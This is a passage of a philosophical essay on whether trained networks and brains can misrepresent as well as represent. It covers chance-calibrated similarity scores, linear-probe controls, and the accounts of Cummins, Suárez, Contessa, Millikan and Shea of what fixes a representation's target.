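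We can give four numbered coffee cups the same structure as the roads that join town A to B, B to C and C to D. We define a relation that holds between cups 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and between no others. If a relation is just a list of pairs, we can define one like this on any set with at least four members, ignoring any extras. So any four distinct activation patterns in any network are isomorphic to the four towns under some relation.

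Hilary Putnam later applied similar reasoning to computers, arguing that any physical system implements any finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. We need only divide the system's history into stretches and label each with the state the automaton should be in at that point.

The philosopher David Lewis answered that some relations are more natural than others, and that only natural ones are eligible. Isaac wants a reply that doesn't give some relations a special metaphysical status. He first demands that a claim of isomorphism have *antecedent structure*, meaning relations that we accept as candidates before we look for a match. For example, the fractions in their usual order are not arranged like the whole numbers, because between any two fractions there is another. We could invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the whole numbers,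 but that would convince nobody that the usual order does. Isaac also demands a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces the mapping.

Isaac's best example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring of the eye and brain carried the layout of the visual scene to the cells they were recording from, but not which of its features the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and dark without success until a slide, pushed too far into the projector, sent a moving line across the cat's field of view and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature that fitted the firing among those that reached the cells through the eye, and could not make one up.

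The coffee cups fail both demands. Someone had to invent the list of numbered pairs to get a match, and nothing about the roads put the cups in that order. Distances between activation patterns do better, because they exist whether or not anyone is looking for a map, and the network's processing of each name determines where its pattern lies. But a researcher who tries forty layers and five ways of measuring distance, then reports the best result, has in effect picked the relation after looking. Even if we count only similarities that a system relies on, as many philosophers would, we still want to know how often a match occurs by chance.

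### What chance can do

The *chance level* of a score is the value to expect from a structure that has nothing to do with the domain. For the order of four towns, it is three out of six order relations, because a random arrangement is as likely to get a given pair right as wrong. There are 24 ways to arrange four towns along a line. One of them gets all six relations right, and three more, each with two neighbours swapped, get five right. So a random arrangement has a 4 in 24 chance, or one in six, of doing at least as well as map Q.

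With only four towns, a high distance correlation can also arise by chance. If we shuffle the labels on map Q in all 24 ways, 4 of the resulting maps correlate with the true distances at 0.73 or better. For map P, 2 of 24 reach 0.61, namely P itself and its mirror image. A mirror image has the same distances as the original, so chance would match the score of even a perfect map of four towns at least 2 times in 24. No distance score for four towns can therefore meet the usual standard of less than one time in twenty. Adding towns quickly makes chance matches rarer. With ten towns, only about 1 random order in 430 gets at least five-sixths of the pairs right.

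Gröger and colleagues turn this shuffling into a general correction. They keep both sets of points, scramble which point goes with which, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. The value that only about 5% of the scrambled scores exceed becomes the threshold τ. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

If the raw score is 0.8 and τ is 0.75, the calibrated score is only 0.2. The method assumes that, under chance, any item could swap places with any other. When items are clustered, such as towns by country, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves the clusters.

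### Reading coordinates out of a layer

Researchers often look for a map in a network by fitting a *linear readout*, a formula that predicts each place's latitude and longitude as a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. Suppose the layer has 4,096 units and we have 1,000 places. Write H for the table of activations, with a row for each place and a column for each unit, and y for the list of latitudes. We need a list of weights w such that

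Hw = y.

That is 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no place's activation pattern is a weighted sum of the others, w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y solves all the equations exactly, whatever values y contains. The readout would fit telephone numbers as perfectly as latitudes, so a perfect fit on the places used for fitting is no evidence of a map.

The standard remedy is to fit the readout on, for example, 800 places and test it on the other 200. Telephone numbers will fail this test, because the weights that fit the first 800 places don't help predict the coordinates of the rest. We can also shuffle the coordinates among the places and repeat the procedure, to see how well the readout does when there is no real relationship to find. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes this control for a classifier, in which researchers shuffled the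 class labels, kept the activations unchanged, and recalculated the accuracy on held-out data.

Testing on held-out places doesn't rule out every shortcut. A name ending in "-ville" suggests the place is in France or North America, so a readout could use spelling to predict location even if the network has learned no geography. Holding out whole countries makes this harder. Another control is to fit the same readout to a network with the same design but random, untrained weights, which still passes on some information about spelling. If that readout does as well as the trained network's, then training did not produce the information the readout uses.

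### Inflated similarity between large models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence was similarity scores that rose with the models' capability. Gröger and colleagues found two ways that chance inflates such scores.

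A network's width, meaning its number of units, can inflate some similarity scores. The popular measure centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between items, much as RSA compares two tables of differences. For unrelated data, CKA's chance level grows with the number of units relative to the number of items, and it approached 0.8 in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. They found the same inflation when they fed identical inputs to random networks that had nothing else in common. In these tests, RSA with a rank correlation stayed near zero, and so did a measure of the share of each item's nearest neighbours that is the same in both networks. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level of the neighbour measure is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

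Depth can also inflate the score. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and any of them could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues then recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Nearly all the similarity scores, including those from CKA, were still too high to be due to chance, so the models do have something in common. But most of the evidence that they grow more alike overall as they improve disappeared.

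In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important contrast is between which items are related and how far apart they are. They added a measure that covers the whole space. It links all the items in each network using the least total length, then counts the links that two networks share. After calibration, this score also rose with capability. They then gave a shared link or neighbour less credit the more its distance differed between the two networks. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value under a mild penalty, and 6% under one so strict that a 10% difference removed nearly all the credit. A stricter penalty has to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the rise with capability also flattened. Large models thus seem to match each other roughly as map P matches the terrain, more in which things are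 close than in how far apart they are.

None of these scores compares a model with the world. Two networks that learned from the same faulty gazetteer could match each other perfectly and both be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue more generally that alignment between models does not settle what their states represent or what would count as an error.

### Why zero similarity is not absence

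A structure unrelated to the domain usually scores at chance level, not zero, so a score of zero is usually the wrong place to draw the line between absent representation and misrepresentation. Chance level is half of the order relations for towns on a line, and it can be 0.8 for CKA.

A score below chance often indicates a great deal of structure. Suppose a network places twenty towns along a road in reverse order. It gets none of the 190 order relations right, which is as unlikely by accident as getting them all right. If the network uses this layout to plan journeys, we would say that it has the road backwards, and its distances may even be perfect. But the calibrated score would be 0, because the formula sets everything below the threshold to 0, so the score would not distinguish this network from one that scatters the towns at random.

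The gazetteer network and the spelling network are also at the bottom of the scale, because their distances correlate with the true distances at −1, the lowest possible value. With three towns, one labelling in six produces this correlation by chance. Only one of the two networks has a map of the region, but both score −1 rather than zero.

A layer can contain a map even when its overall score is close to chance. If two of its 4,096 dimensions carry each town's position and the rest vary widely for other reasons, distances in the full space will hardly reflect the geography, but a readout trained on some towns could still recover the positions of others. A score near chance therefore means only that one measure of one set of relations showed no match.

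## Targets fixed independently of the match

If the gazetteer network has a map of the terrain and the spelling network has none, something other than the match must explain the difference. Several philosophers think this other factor determines what a vehicle is about, independently of how well the two match. On their view, a vehicle that matches its target poorly misrepresents it, but still has that target however poor the match is.

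In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2010) shows an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge and points out that the same lines could have represented the forces on a telegraph line, in which case we might judge their accuracy very differently. We therefore need to know what a graph represents before we can judge its accuracy. Similarity scores have the same limitation, because someone has to choose the domain before calculating them.

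### A chess program with the wrong board

The philosopher Robert Cummins gives the fullest version of the view in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He begins with error and asks what representation must be like for it to be possible. His main example is a chess program in an endgame, with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The program stores each position as a grid that lists which piece is on which square. To evaluate a move, a look-ahead routine works out the position, P2, that would follow a short sequence of moves. The grid should fit P2, but the routine builds one that fits a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, so the program rejects the move.

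The grid's content is P3, because P3 is the position it fits. Its target is P2, because the routine built the grid to stand for the position after those moves. Cummins writes that "error lives in the gap between target and content," and the gap can exist only if the two vary independently. If the grid's fit also determined its target, the target would be P3 and the program would have made no mistake.

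Cummins calls the mechanisms that fix targets *intenders*. The simplest kind is a variable in a program. Suppose the chess program has a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, and the programmer designed the rest of the program to treat whatever grid is in that variable as the current position. Putting a grid there makes the current position its target, whether or not the grid matches it, and the state of the game determines which position that is. Cummins thinks perception works similarly. If the function of a visual system is to represent the layout of nearby objects, then the target of whatever it produces is the actual layout at that moment.

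A vehicle is therefore never right or wrong by itself. If P3 later comes up in the game, the same grid will be correct in CURRENT_POSITION. A vehicle also cannot fix its target by describing it. Cummins imagines a representation with the content "The Eiffel Tower is my target". When someone reads those words, their language system produces something like this representation, but its target is then the meaning of the sentence rather than the tower.

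Cummins ties the target to the system's design: it is what the rest of the system takes a vehicle from a given source to stand for. He doesn't define the target as whatever the system would have to represent in order to succeed, because success depends on many other things. A program might misjudge the consequences of a move, reject the move for that reason, and win because the move was bad for some other reason. We want to call this a lucky error, but we couldn't if success defined the target.

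Cummins uses the word "represent" in an unusual way. Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, explains that for Cummins a vehicle represents everything it is isomorphic to, and all of those things equally. On this usage, the faulty grid represents P3 and is merely applied to P2, which it does not represent. Most people would say that it misrepresents P2. Cummins still holds that structural match fixes content, and denies only that a vehicle has to match its target.

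### Size and seriousness

In the book's third chapter, *More about Error*, Cummins replaces the choice between correct and incorrect with accuracy, which comes in degrees. A sentence is either true or false, but accuracy is a relation between a vehicle and its target, and one map can fit a region better than another. The target stays fixed as accuracy falls, so a map is still about the region however inaccurate it becomes.

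He also separates the size of an error from its seriousness, which depends on how much the outcome relies on accuracy. Treating weight as mass can produce large errors, but they do no harm if the task is only to tell which of two nearby objects has more mass. A small error can be very serious, as it is for the people who die each year from eating the wrong mushroom. Map P, one of our earlier maps of four towns on a straight road, had the last town six units too far away, which doesn't matter to a passenger who only wants to know the next stop.

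Accuracy also differs from effectiveness. A map that leaves out and distorts a great deal may be more useful on a single atlas page than an accurate one that is unreadable at that size. Cummins's other example is a field mouse that has to recognise hawks in a sky full of crows. A quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks but never misses a hawk is less accurate than a slower, more careful one, yet it may keep the mouse alive longer. If we defined accuracy as whatever works, we could no longer say that a more accurate representation is sometimes less useful.

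This matters for trained networks because training favors whatever lowers error on the task. A network can do well with a distorted map if the distortions rarely affect its answers, so good performance is weak evidence that its map is accurate.

### Errors a layer cannot avoid

Some errors happen because the vehicles available can't express the truth. Cummins calls these *forced errors*, a term he takes from tennis. A system makes a forced error about a target t when

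1. R is the system's scheme for representing the domain that t belongs to,
2. the system applies r, an element of R, to t, and
3. no element of R represents t.

An error is *unforced* if R contains an element that represents t but the system used a different one. A mapmaker with only three colours is sometimes forced to give two neighbouring countries the same colour. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse has made an unforced error. The gazetteer network's error is also unforced, because the layer that puts Norton at (0.4, 0.5) could equally have put it at (0.4, 0.1).

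Now suppose that the town network has to pass its geography through a layer with a single unit, and that later layers treat the difference between two values as the distance between two towns. Three points on a line can't have the towns' distances of 30, 40 and 50 km, because on a line the longest distance is the sum of the other two. The layout with the smallest total squared error puts Norton in the middle, with distances of about 23, 33 and 57 km. Each distance is wrong by nearly 7 km, and further training can't remove all of the error. (The order of the distances is still right, so the error isn't serious for a network that only has to name the nearer of two towns.)

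The same unit could encode the layout perfectly under another scheme, in which the first decimal place gives the east–west coordinate and the second gives the north–south coordinate. Ashby would be 0.11, Norton 0.41 and Corby 0.45, and later layers that could separate the digits would recover every position. Whether a layer "cannot encode" a domain therefore depends on how the rest of the network decodes its output. Cummins likewise distinguishes what a scheme can represent from a system's ability to use it. For example, Galileo used the area of a figure to represent the distance a moving body travels. When the acceleration wasn't uniform, the figure had a curved side, and he couldn't compare its area with others using the geometry of his day.

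Cummins's first condition, that a layer must be the system's scheme for a domain, determines whether a layer that can't encode the domain is making a forced error or has no representation of it. The one-unit layer meets this condition if later layers turn its values into driving times, so it can misrepresent the domain even though it has too little capacity to get it right. The spelling network's layer doesn't meet the condition, so it has no representation of the domain, even if it has room for a map of a continent.

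A dead layer is harder to classify. Suppose the single unit outputs 0.3 for every town. If we still call it the network's scheme for geography, the conditions imply that it makes a forced error about nearly everything, which seems wrong. A stopped clock shows the wrong time because its hands could have stood elsewhere and shown a different time. A layer with only one possible state can't represent the towns as arranged one way rather than another, and it gives later layers no variation to respond to. Cummins takes the notion of an adequate scheme as primitive, and his conditions set no minimum. A reasonable minimum would be that the layer can take at least two states that affect the rest of the network differently. This restricts the range of possible vehicles without requiring any likeness to the domain.

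### A target outside the matching set

Bartels defends the structural theory, but he also has a separate mechanism fix the target. On his account, matching only makes a vehicle a *potential* representation of what it matches. Pero and Suárez illustrate his view with a vehicle B and four candidate targets, A1 to A4, of which B matches only A1 and A2.

To make this concrete, let B be an unlabelled sketch of four dots in a row, joined by three lines. The candidates are the roads of four valleys, each with four villages. In A1 and A2 the road joins the villages in a row. In A3, three of the villages each have a road only to the fourth, and in A4 the roads form a ring. Bartels's verdicts depend on what the mechanism picks:

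- If a surveyor drew the sketch to show A1, it represents A1 correctly.
- If she drew it to show A3, it misrepresents A3.
- Nobody drew it to show A4, so it doesn't represent A4, correctly or incorrectly.

The sketch fails to match both A3 and A4, so Bartels can answer the charge that his theory doesn't distinguish misrepresentation from no representation.

Pero and Suárez reply that the structural part of the theory contributes nothing to this answer. A3 and A4 are both outside the matching set, and the only difference between them is that the surveyor chose A3. Since she can choose a target that the sketch doesn't match, matching isn't necessary for representation either. They conclude that the mechanism alone determines what is represented, and that Bartels's account becomes one on which a vehicle represents whatever its users give it the function of representing.

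They are right about the line between error and absence, but "all the work" is an exaggeration. We need the match to explain why the sketch is correct about A1 and incorrect about A3, because the surveyor might have chosen either. Bartels can fall back on the claim that matching is a condition of representing *correctly*. Ghins defends something close to this in *The structural view of representation*, where he argues that a transfer of structure is necessary, though not sufficient, for a representation to succeed. This position is sensible, but anyone who adopts it has given up the idea that match is part of what makes a vehicle represent its domain.

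Suárez also raises an objection about cases where the match is perfect. Suppose the surveyor drew the sketch to show A1, and a walker takes it for a sketch of A2. Suárez calls this *mistargetting*. The two valleys have the same layout, so the sketch matches both equally well, and everything the walker reads off it is true of A2. But she is mistaken about what the sketch represents, and nobody could detect the mistake from structure alone.

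On Cummins's account, by contrast, the sketch represents A1 and A2 equally, and the walker has applied it to A2, which it fits, so she has made no representational error. The disagreement has practical consequences for a network. Suppose a network has learned two mazes with the same layout and uses its map of the first whenever it is in the second. All its routes will be correct. But if someone moves a wall in the first maze and lets the network explore it again, its routes in the second will start to go wrong. Suárez's description explains why, because it specifies which maze the map belongs to. Cummins can count the map as correct until the wall moves and incorrect afterwards, but he has to explain the change by how the network maintains its maps, not by what the map represented.

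### Shuffled and blank maps

In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa distinguishes levels of representation, which helps with extreme cases. The London Underground's logo and a map of it both *denote* the network, because people have agreed to use them to refer to it. Unlike the logo, the map is also an *epistemic representation*, which means that a user can draw conclusions about the network from it, such as how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. These conclusions need only be *valid*, meaning that they follow from the map as the user interprets it. If they are also true, Contessa calls them *sound*.

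On Contessa's view, a representation is more faithful when more of the valid conclusions drawn from it are true. A 1930s map of the London Underground shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus. The conclusion that no direct train runs between them is valid but now false, because the Victoria line joins them. The old map is still a map of today's Underground for someone who uses it as one, and it is partly faithful. A representation can also be *completely unfaithful*, which means that every valid conclusion drawn from it is false. A map can therefore become less faithful without representing its target any less.

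If a printer assigns the names on a map of twenty towns to the dots at random, one name on average will land on the correct dot. About half of all conclusions such as "Ashby is west of Corby" will be true, so the match is at chance level, yet the map seems to misrepresent the region. A driver who trusts it is worse off than one with no map, because she will set out confidently in the wrong direction. Cummins and Contessa both count this as misrepresentation, because someone is applying the map to the region and reading it in the usual way. If spilled ink had produced the same marks by chance and nobody used them as a map, neither would find any error in them.

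The result changes if the printer scatters all the ink at random in specks, instead of shuffling only the names, so that no dots, lines or names remain. The printer may still have been asked for a map of this region, but the reader can no longer draw any conclusion from the sheet, true or false. The sheet therefore fails Contessa's test for epistemic representation. It also fails Cummins's second condition for forced error, because he requires an element of a scheme to be well formed, and scattered specks don't form a map, even a badly drawn one. So these accounts do recognise the absence of representation, but their criterion is whether the sheet is legible, even though the sheet with shuffled names and the sheet with scattered specks might both match the terrain at chance level.

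Whether a blank sheet labelled "Paris" misrepresents the city depends even more on how people read it. If the convention is that a map shows every street, the sheet implies that Paris has no streets, and so badly misrepresents it. If blank paper means only that nobody has surveyed the area, readers can infer nothing about Paris from the sheet, which just denotes the city as the logo denotes the Underground. A chart of open sea can be almost blank and completely accurate, because sailors take blank areas to be free of rocks and islands.

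The label doesn't settle what the target is, for the reason Cummins gave about the Eiffel Tower. The same sheet could be a printer's test of a typeface, and its target would then have nothing to do with the city. Likewise, researchers don't settle a layer's target by labelling it "the map layer". Cummins remarks that programmers name variables after their targets, so the target comes before the name.

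### Does any assigned job suffice?

If having a job is enough to fix a target, and having a target is enough for error, representation seems far too easy to achieve. I could give a brick the job of representing tomorrow's weather, and the brick would presumably then misrepresent it. A network with random weights that an engineer intends to train as a route planner would already badly misrepresent the roads before any training. Calling these cases misrepresentation explains nothing about what the brick or the network does.

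Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, requires more than stipulation. A vehicle must direct informed users to its target and let them draw *specific* conclusions about it, ones they couldn't have drawn equally well from any other arbitrary sign. Suppose two pens on a sheet of paper stand for two ships at sea. By moving the pens, we can work out that the ships' paths may cross and that they may collide. If the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, we learn much less. The graph of the Forth Rail Bridge might serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but it conveys nothing about the city that another emblem wouldn't. The brick and the unsurveyed blank sheet fail this test, but the map with shuffled names passes because the conclusions it supports don't have to be true.

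Millikan's reply suits networks better, because it doesn't need a person to draw the conclusions. In her own theory, one part of a system produces vehicles, and another part, the consumer, has been shaped by selection or learning to read them by a definite rule. A vehicle has content only if that rule applies to it. Nothing reads the brick by any rule. In the random network, later layers respond to earlier ones, but learning hasn't yet shaped them to read anything.

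She also thinks that Cummins needs such a rule for his own example. The faulty grid could fit any chess position under some reading, so without a rule there is no fact about whether it fits P2. And if match alone makes a vehicle correct, the vehicle can be correct even when the system that uses it fails. Suppose we join the first half of one town network to the second half of another. The first half puts east–west position in unit 1, but the second half uses unit 1 for north–south position. All the distances in the layer are right, but the combined network treats east as north. It seems Cummins would have to call the layer correct, while Millikan's rule explains the error.

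Her rule also suits activation spaces because it applies to a whole range of possible vehicles. In her example, turning a bee's dance by 20° turns the direction it indicates for the nectar by 20°. A single dance has little structure that matches anything, and the same is true of a single point such as (0.4, 0.1). The chess grid is a misleading model for networks in this respect because a single grid does have structure, in its pieces and squares.

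### Targets without a user

Contessa holds that something is an epistemic representation only for some user, and Suárez makes the direction of a representation depend on people's intended uses. On a strict reading, a layer could then represent towns for the researcher who fits a readout to it, but not for the network. Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, argues that Suárez's account is insufficient for neural representations because they belong to the physical and functional properties of neural systems. If he is right, something in the network or its past has to fix what the layer represents, as the surveyor did for the sketch.

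The training objective is an obvious candidate for what fixes a network's target. If training penalises a network for wrong driving times between real towns, it is natural to say that its target is the real roads. The spelling network's objective never involved distances, so this criterion rightly gives that network no geographical target. But an objective applies to a network's outputs and doesn't assign separate functions to the layers in between. One layer may handle spelling and another positions, though the same objective shaped both. An objective can also omit the domain of interest. Next-word prediction doesn't explicitly require a language model to represent towns, and whether the model's target is the text or the world is also disputed.

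The role of a state in the computation is closer to what Cummins meant by a target. If later layers calculate the distance between two points and convert it into a driving time, they use the points as positions, much as the chess program uses the contents of CURRENT_POSITION as the current position. Researchers can test this by moving a point and seeing whether the driving times change accordingly. In a trained network, though, no programmer specified how later layers should use a state, so we have to infer this from what the layers do. If we count everything they do, including their errors, we will end up with a target that the network never misrepresents.

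Role also leaves open which objects the points represent. The same arithmetic can show that the points stand for positions, but it would work equally well for towns in Peru or stars in a cluster.

Causal history can fix a pattern's target independently of how well the two match. The name "Norton" reached the training data because people used it for a particular town, and this history connects the network's pattern for the name to that town, however inaccurately the network locates it. According to Millikan, Cummins's notion of function is also historical, because a mechanism's function depends on what past selection favoured it for doing. Training plays a comparable role in a network when it keeps the weights that produced states helpful for the task.

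But history alone doesn't determine a network's target, because it connects the network to too many things. The gazetteer network's patterns trace back to the towns, a surveyor's notes and a faulty book. The spelling network's patterns also trace back to the real Norton, since the same name reached its training data in the same way. Their role rules out a geographical target, because later layers use them only to fill in missing letters.

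The candidates therefore work better together than separately. History determines which towns the network represents, role determines which relation between them it is supposed to capture, and the objective sets a standard by which some of its outputs count as mistakes. Combined, they allow the gazetteer network to be wrong about the roads, provided that the roads and not the book set the standard. The random network can't be wrong in this way because it has no target.

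An exact duplicate of a trained network is a difficult case for any historical condition. If someone copies the weights, the copy plausibly inherits its target from the original. But if a random number generator produced the same weights by chance, that network would plan the same routes and make the same mistakes without having any past connection with a town. A strict historical account implies that it represents nothing until someone starts using it. An account based on role allows that the network has a map but can't determine which town the map represents.

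## Similarity that a system relies on

A map's role and history can tie it to a domain even if the two don't match at all, but then it is unclear why structure should matter. Other views hold that a structural correspondence makes a representation only when a system *exploits* it, meaning that the system's success at some task depends on the correspondence. On these views, a very inaccurate map can still be a map, provided that its user fails because of the inaccuracy.

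A system can closely match the structure of something without relying on that match. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the sheet of cells has much the same layout as the scene. One hypothesis is that this layout only saves wiring, because cells that respond to nearby points need strong connections to each other. If so, Artiga argues, we could move some of the cells without changing their inputs or outputs, and the animal would see as well as before.

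This suggests a test, which Artiga adopts from earlier writers. We have evidence that a system exploits the correspondence between two sets of relations if strengthening that correspondence makes the system more likely to succeed and weakening it makes success less likely. The test has to change the relations while leaving each vehicle paired with its own thing in the world. A network that only needs to tell Ashby, Norton and Corby apart would fail if we merged two of its points, but that would show only that it needs three different points.

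### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski turn the idea of reliance into a causal claim. They first use the notion of function to explain what success could mean for a part of a mechanism. A heart pumps blood and makes rhythmic sounds, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how it contributes to circulation. An internal map likewise gets its function from what it contributes to a larger capacity, such as navigation.

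They then borrow the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. X causes Y if there are circumstances in which some intervention on X alone would change Y. The intervention must not reach Y by another route. (Drugging a rat to disturb its map would prove little if the drug also made the rat too sleepy to walk.)

Here X is the degree of similarity between the map and its target, and Y is the degree of success, measured for example by the share of trials on which an animal finds food. If similarity causes success, raising X should raise Y and lowering X should lower it. *Neural Representations Unobserved* describes two ways of lowering X on an ordinary map. A mapmaker could use one dot for both Paris and Rome, or put Rome north of Paris. Either change should reduce a traveller's odds of succeeding other than by luck.

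Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat sleeps or plans a route, and the rat may use these sequences to compare routes and pick the shortest.

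Suppose an experimenter puts a rat in a maze it knows and distorts the pattern of joint firing by a controlled amount. If the rat relies on the match between that pattern and the maze, it should find the food less often, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect its success to fall in proportion to the distortion. This thought experiment illustrates what reliance would look like, but it doesn't show how much distortion a rat can tolerate.

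### Why the map alone is not the cause

An experimenter can change the similarity only by changing the map or the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's structure determines what the rat *does*, but whether this succeeds also depends on the maze. They therefore reject the seemingly simpler explanation that the map's structure causes the rat's success, with no role for similarity. A T-shaped maze with food in one arm illustrates their point.

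| | Food in the left arm | Food in the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows food on the left | rat finds food | rat goes hungry |
| Map shows food on the right | rat goes hungry | rat finds food |

Switching the map from left to right always changes which way the rat turns. This makes the rat likely to fail in one maze and likely to succeed in the other, so success generally depends on whether the map matches the maze, rather than on which version of the map the rat has. Woodward requires causal relationships to be systematic and to hold across a range of circumstances, and the relationship between similarity and success meets both requirements.

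A rat with a bad map fails because of how the map compares with the maze. This is true even if, as one could reply, the map and the maze are joint causes and "similarity" is only a name for the combinations that work.

A change in the world can also lower the similarity, even if the model stays the same. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and nobody retrains a language model that answers "Warsaw". If the model's task is to name the capital, it now fails.

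### How much similarity is enough

Beyond some value of X, more similarity may stop improving success or even reduce it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a more detailed map takes more time and computation, and that a map can fit past data too closely. A map that records exactly how long each road took to drive on one snowy morning will predict tomorrow's journeys worse than a rougher one.

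To see what this implies for bad maps, suppose a delivery robot has to pick the right gate out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. We vary how well its internal map matches the site, from 0 (no better than an unrelated map) to 1 (perfect), and record how often the robot picks the right gate. The numbers are invented.

| Similarity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
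| Success | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The flat stretch from 0.8 upwards illustrates Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's upper limit. The flat stretch up to 0.2 is an addition to their account. They set no lower limit, and for simplicity they even suppose that similarity helps from its lowest value upwards. Adding a lower limit is tempting because it seems to supply a point below which the map is no use to the robot and so, perhaps, doesn't represent the site at all.

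However, the flat stretch does not reliably indicate that representation is absent. For a robot whose map has a similarity score of 0.1, raising the score to 0.2 makes no difference, but raising it to 0.6 increases the robot's success rate from 25% to 65%. This robot meets Woodward's condition, which requires only that *some* intervention on similarity would change success, and the map's low similarity explains why the robot does no better than guessing. If a robot ignored its map, its curve would be flat from end to end.

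It therefore matters whether the curve rises anywhere, not where a particular map is on it. This gives the right result for both the gazetteer network, which plans better routes once we correct its layout, and the spelling network, which can't plan any even then.

The length of the flat stretch also depends on the task. Suppose a robot's chance of taking the correct turn at a two-way junction rises steadily from 50% to 100% as similarity goes from 0 to 1, and a long delivery requires ten correct turns in a row.

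| Similarity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Ten junctions | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

Every improvement in the map helps on a delivery with one junction, but with ten junctions, success hardly changes until similarity passes 0.4. If that flat stretch marked an absence of representation, a map with a similarity score of 0.3 would represent the site on short deliveries but not on long ones.

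A curve can also look flat because we have plotted success against the wrong measure. Map P shows four towns in the right order but places the last one too far away. Correcting that distance would improve the correlation but would not help a passenger who only wants to know the next stop. That passenger still relies on the map for the order of the towns.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski write that a mechanism can fail because its map is not "(sufficiently)" similar to the target, but they don't say how much similarity is sufficient. Since they are describing mechanisms that already contain a structural representation, "sufficiently" most naturally means similar enough for the task, rather than similar enough to count as a representation. On that reading, a map that isn't similar enough is still a representation, and the mechanism fails because the map is too inaccurate for the task.

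### Success in the past

To apply this account, we need to know what counts as success for a system and which of its many correspondences it relies on. The philosopher Nicholas Shea looks for both answers in the system's history.

*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea, 2013) starts from the complaint that isomorphisms are too easy to find. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and in Shea's simplified version the number of waggles corresponds to the distance to the nectar. Shea compares two ways of pairing dances with distances.

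| Waggles | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the first pairing, the distance is 300 m divided by the number of waggles, while the second has no obvious pattern. Both are isomorphisms, since each dance has its own distance. The first gives the content of the dances because bees that watched three waggles flew 100 m, which helped them survive and reproduce when there was nectar there. If the bees had instead flown the distances in the second column, and had found nectar there often enough, the second pairing would give the content. Shea concludes that the isomorphism alone does not help explain why the dances have the content they do.

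Structure plays a larger part in his later work. As Williams explains the theory, an outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped to create or maintain the disposition that now produces it. They can do this through natural selection, learning from feedback, or keeping an individual alive. For example, a frog snaps at small dark things that fly past because such things were usually flies, so it fails when it catches something that isn't food.

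Shea sets two requirements for a structural correspondence to give a map its content. Later processing must respond to the relations among the vehicles, and the match between these relations and relations in the world must help explain the system's success. The rat's place cells seem to meet both. The rat uses their joint firing to choose routes, and the routes lead efficiently to food because cells that fire together correspond to places that are close together. The bee dance doesn't meet the first requirement, since a watching bee acts on one dance and doesn't need to compare it with others.

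Shea allows the match to be approximate. Suppose each millisecond of delay between the firing of two place cells corresponds to 1 cm of distance, so that delays of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds correspond to 10, 20 and 30 cm. If the actual distances are 11, 19 and 32 cm, the errors are 1, 1 and 2 cm, and the correspondence can still explain why the rat takes nearly the shortest route. A rate of 1.5 cm per millisecond would give errors of 4, 11 and 13 cm. Shea proposes to compare candidate correspondences in this way over the occasions when success was shaping the rat's behaviour.

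But the map doesn't necessarily represent the relation it fits most closely. The delays might match differences in brightness between places better than they match distances. The map would still represent distances, because these directly explain why one route is shorter than another, whereas brightness could matter only by varying with distance. Shea also wants the amount of misfit to reflect how often the behaviour failed. If the rat took some poor routes while it was learning, a good account of its map should allow that the map may have been somewhat wrong on those occasions.

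On this theory, whether a map represents its target depends on whether the correspondence between them was once close enough to help explain success, not on how well they match now. A map that meets this condition can later become inaccurate to any degree and still represent its target. Shea doesn't give a general threshold for how close the correspondence must be, and the robot's junctions suggest that no single threshold would suit every task.

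### Two tests for language models

Williams applies Shea's ideas to large language models and divides exploitation into two questions.

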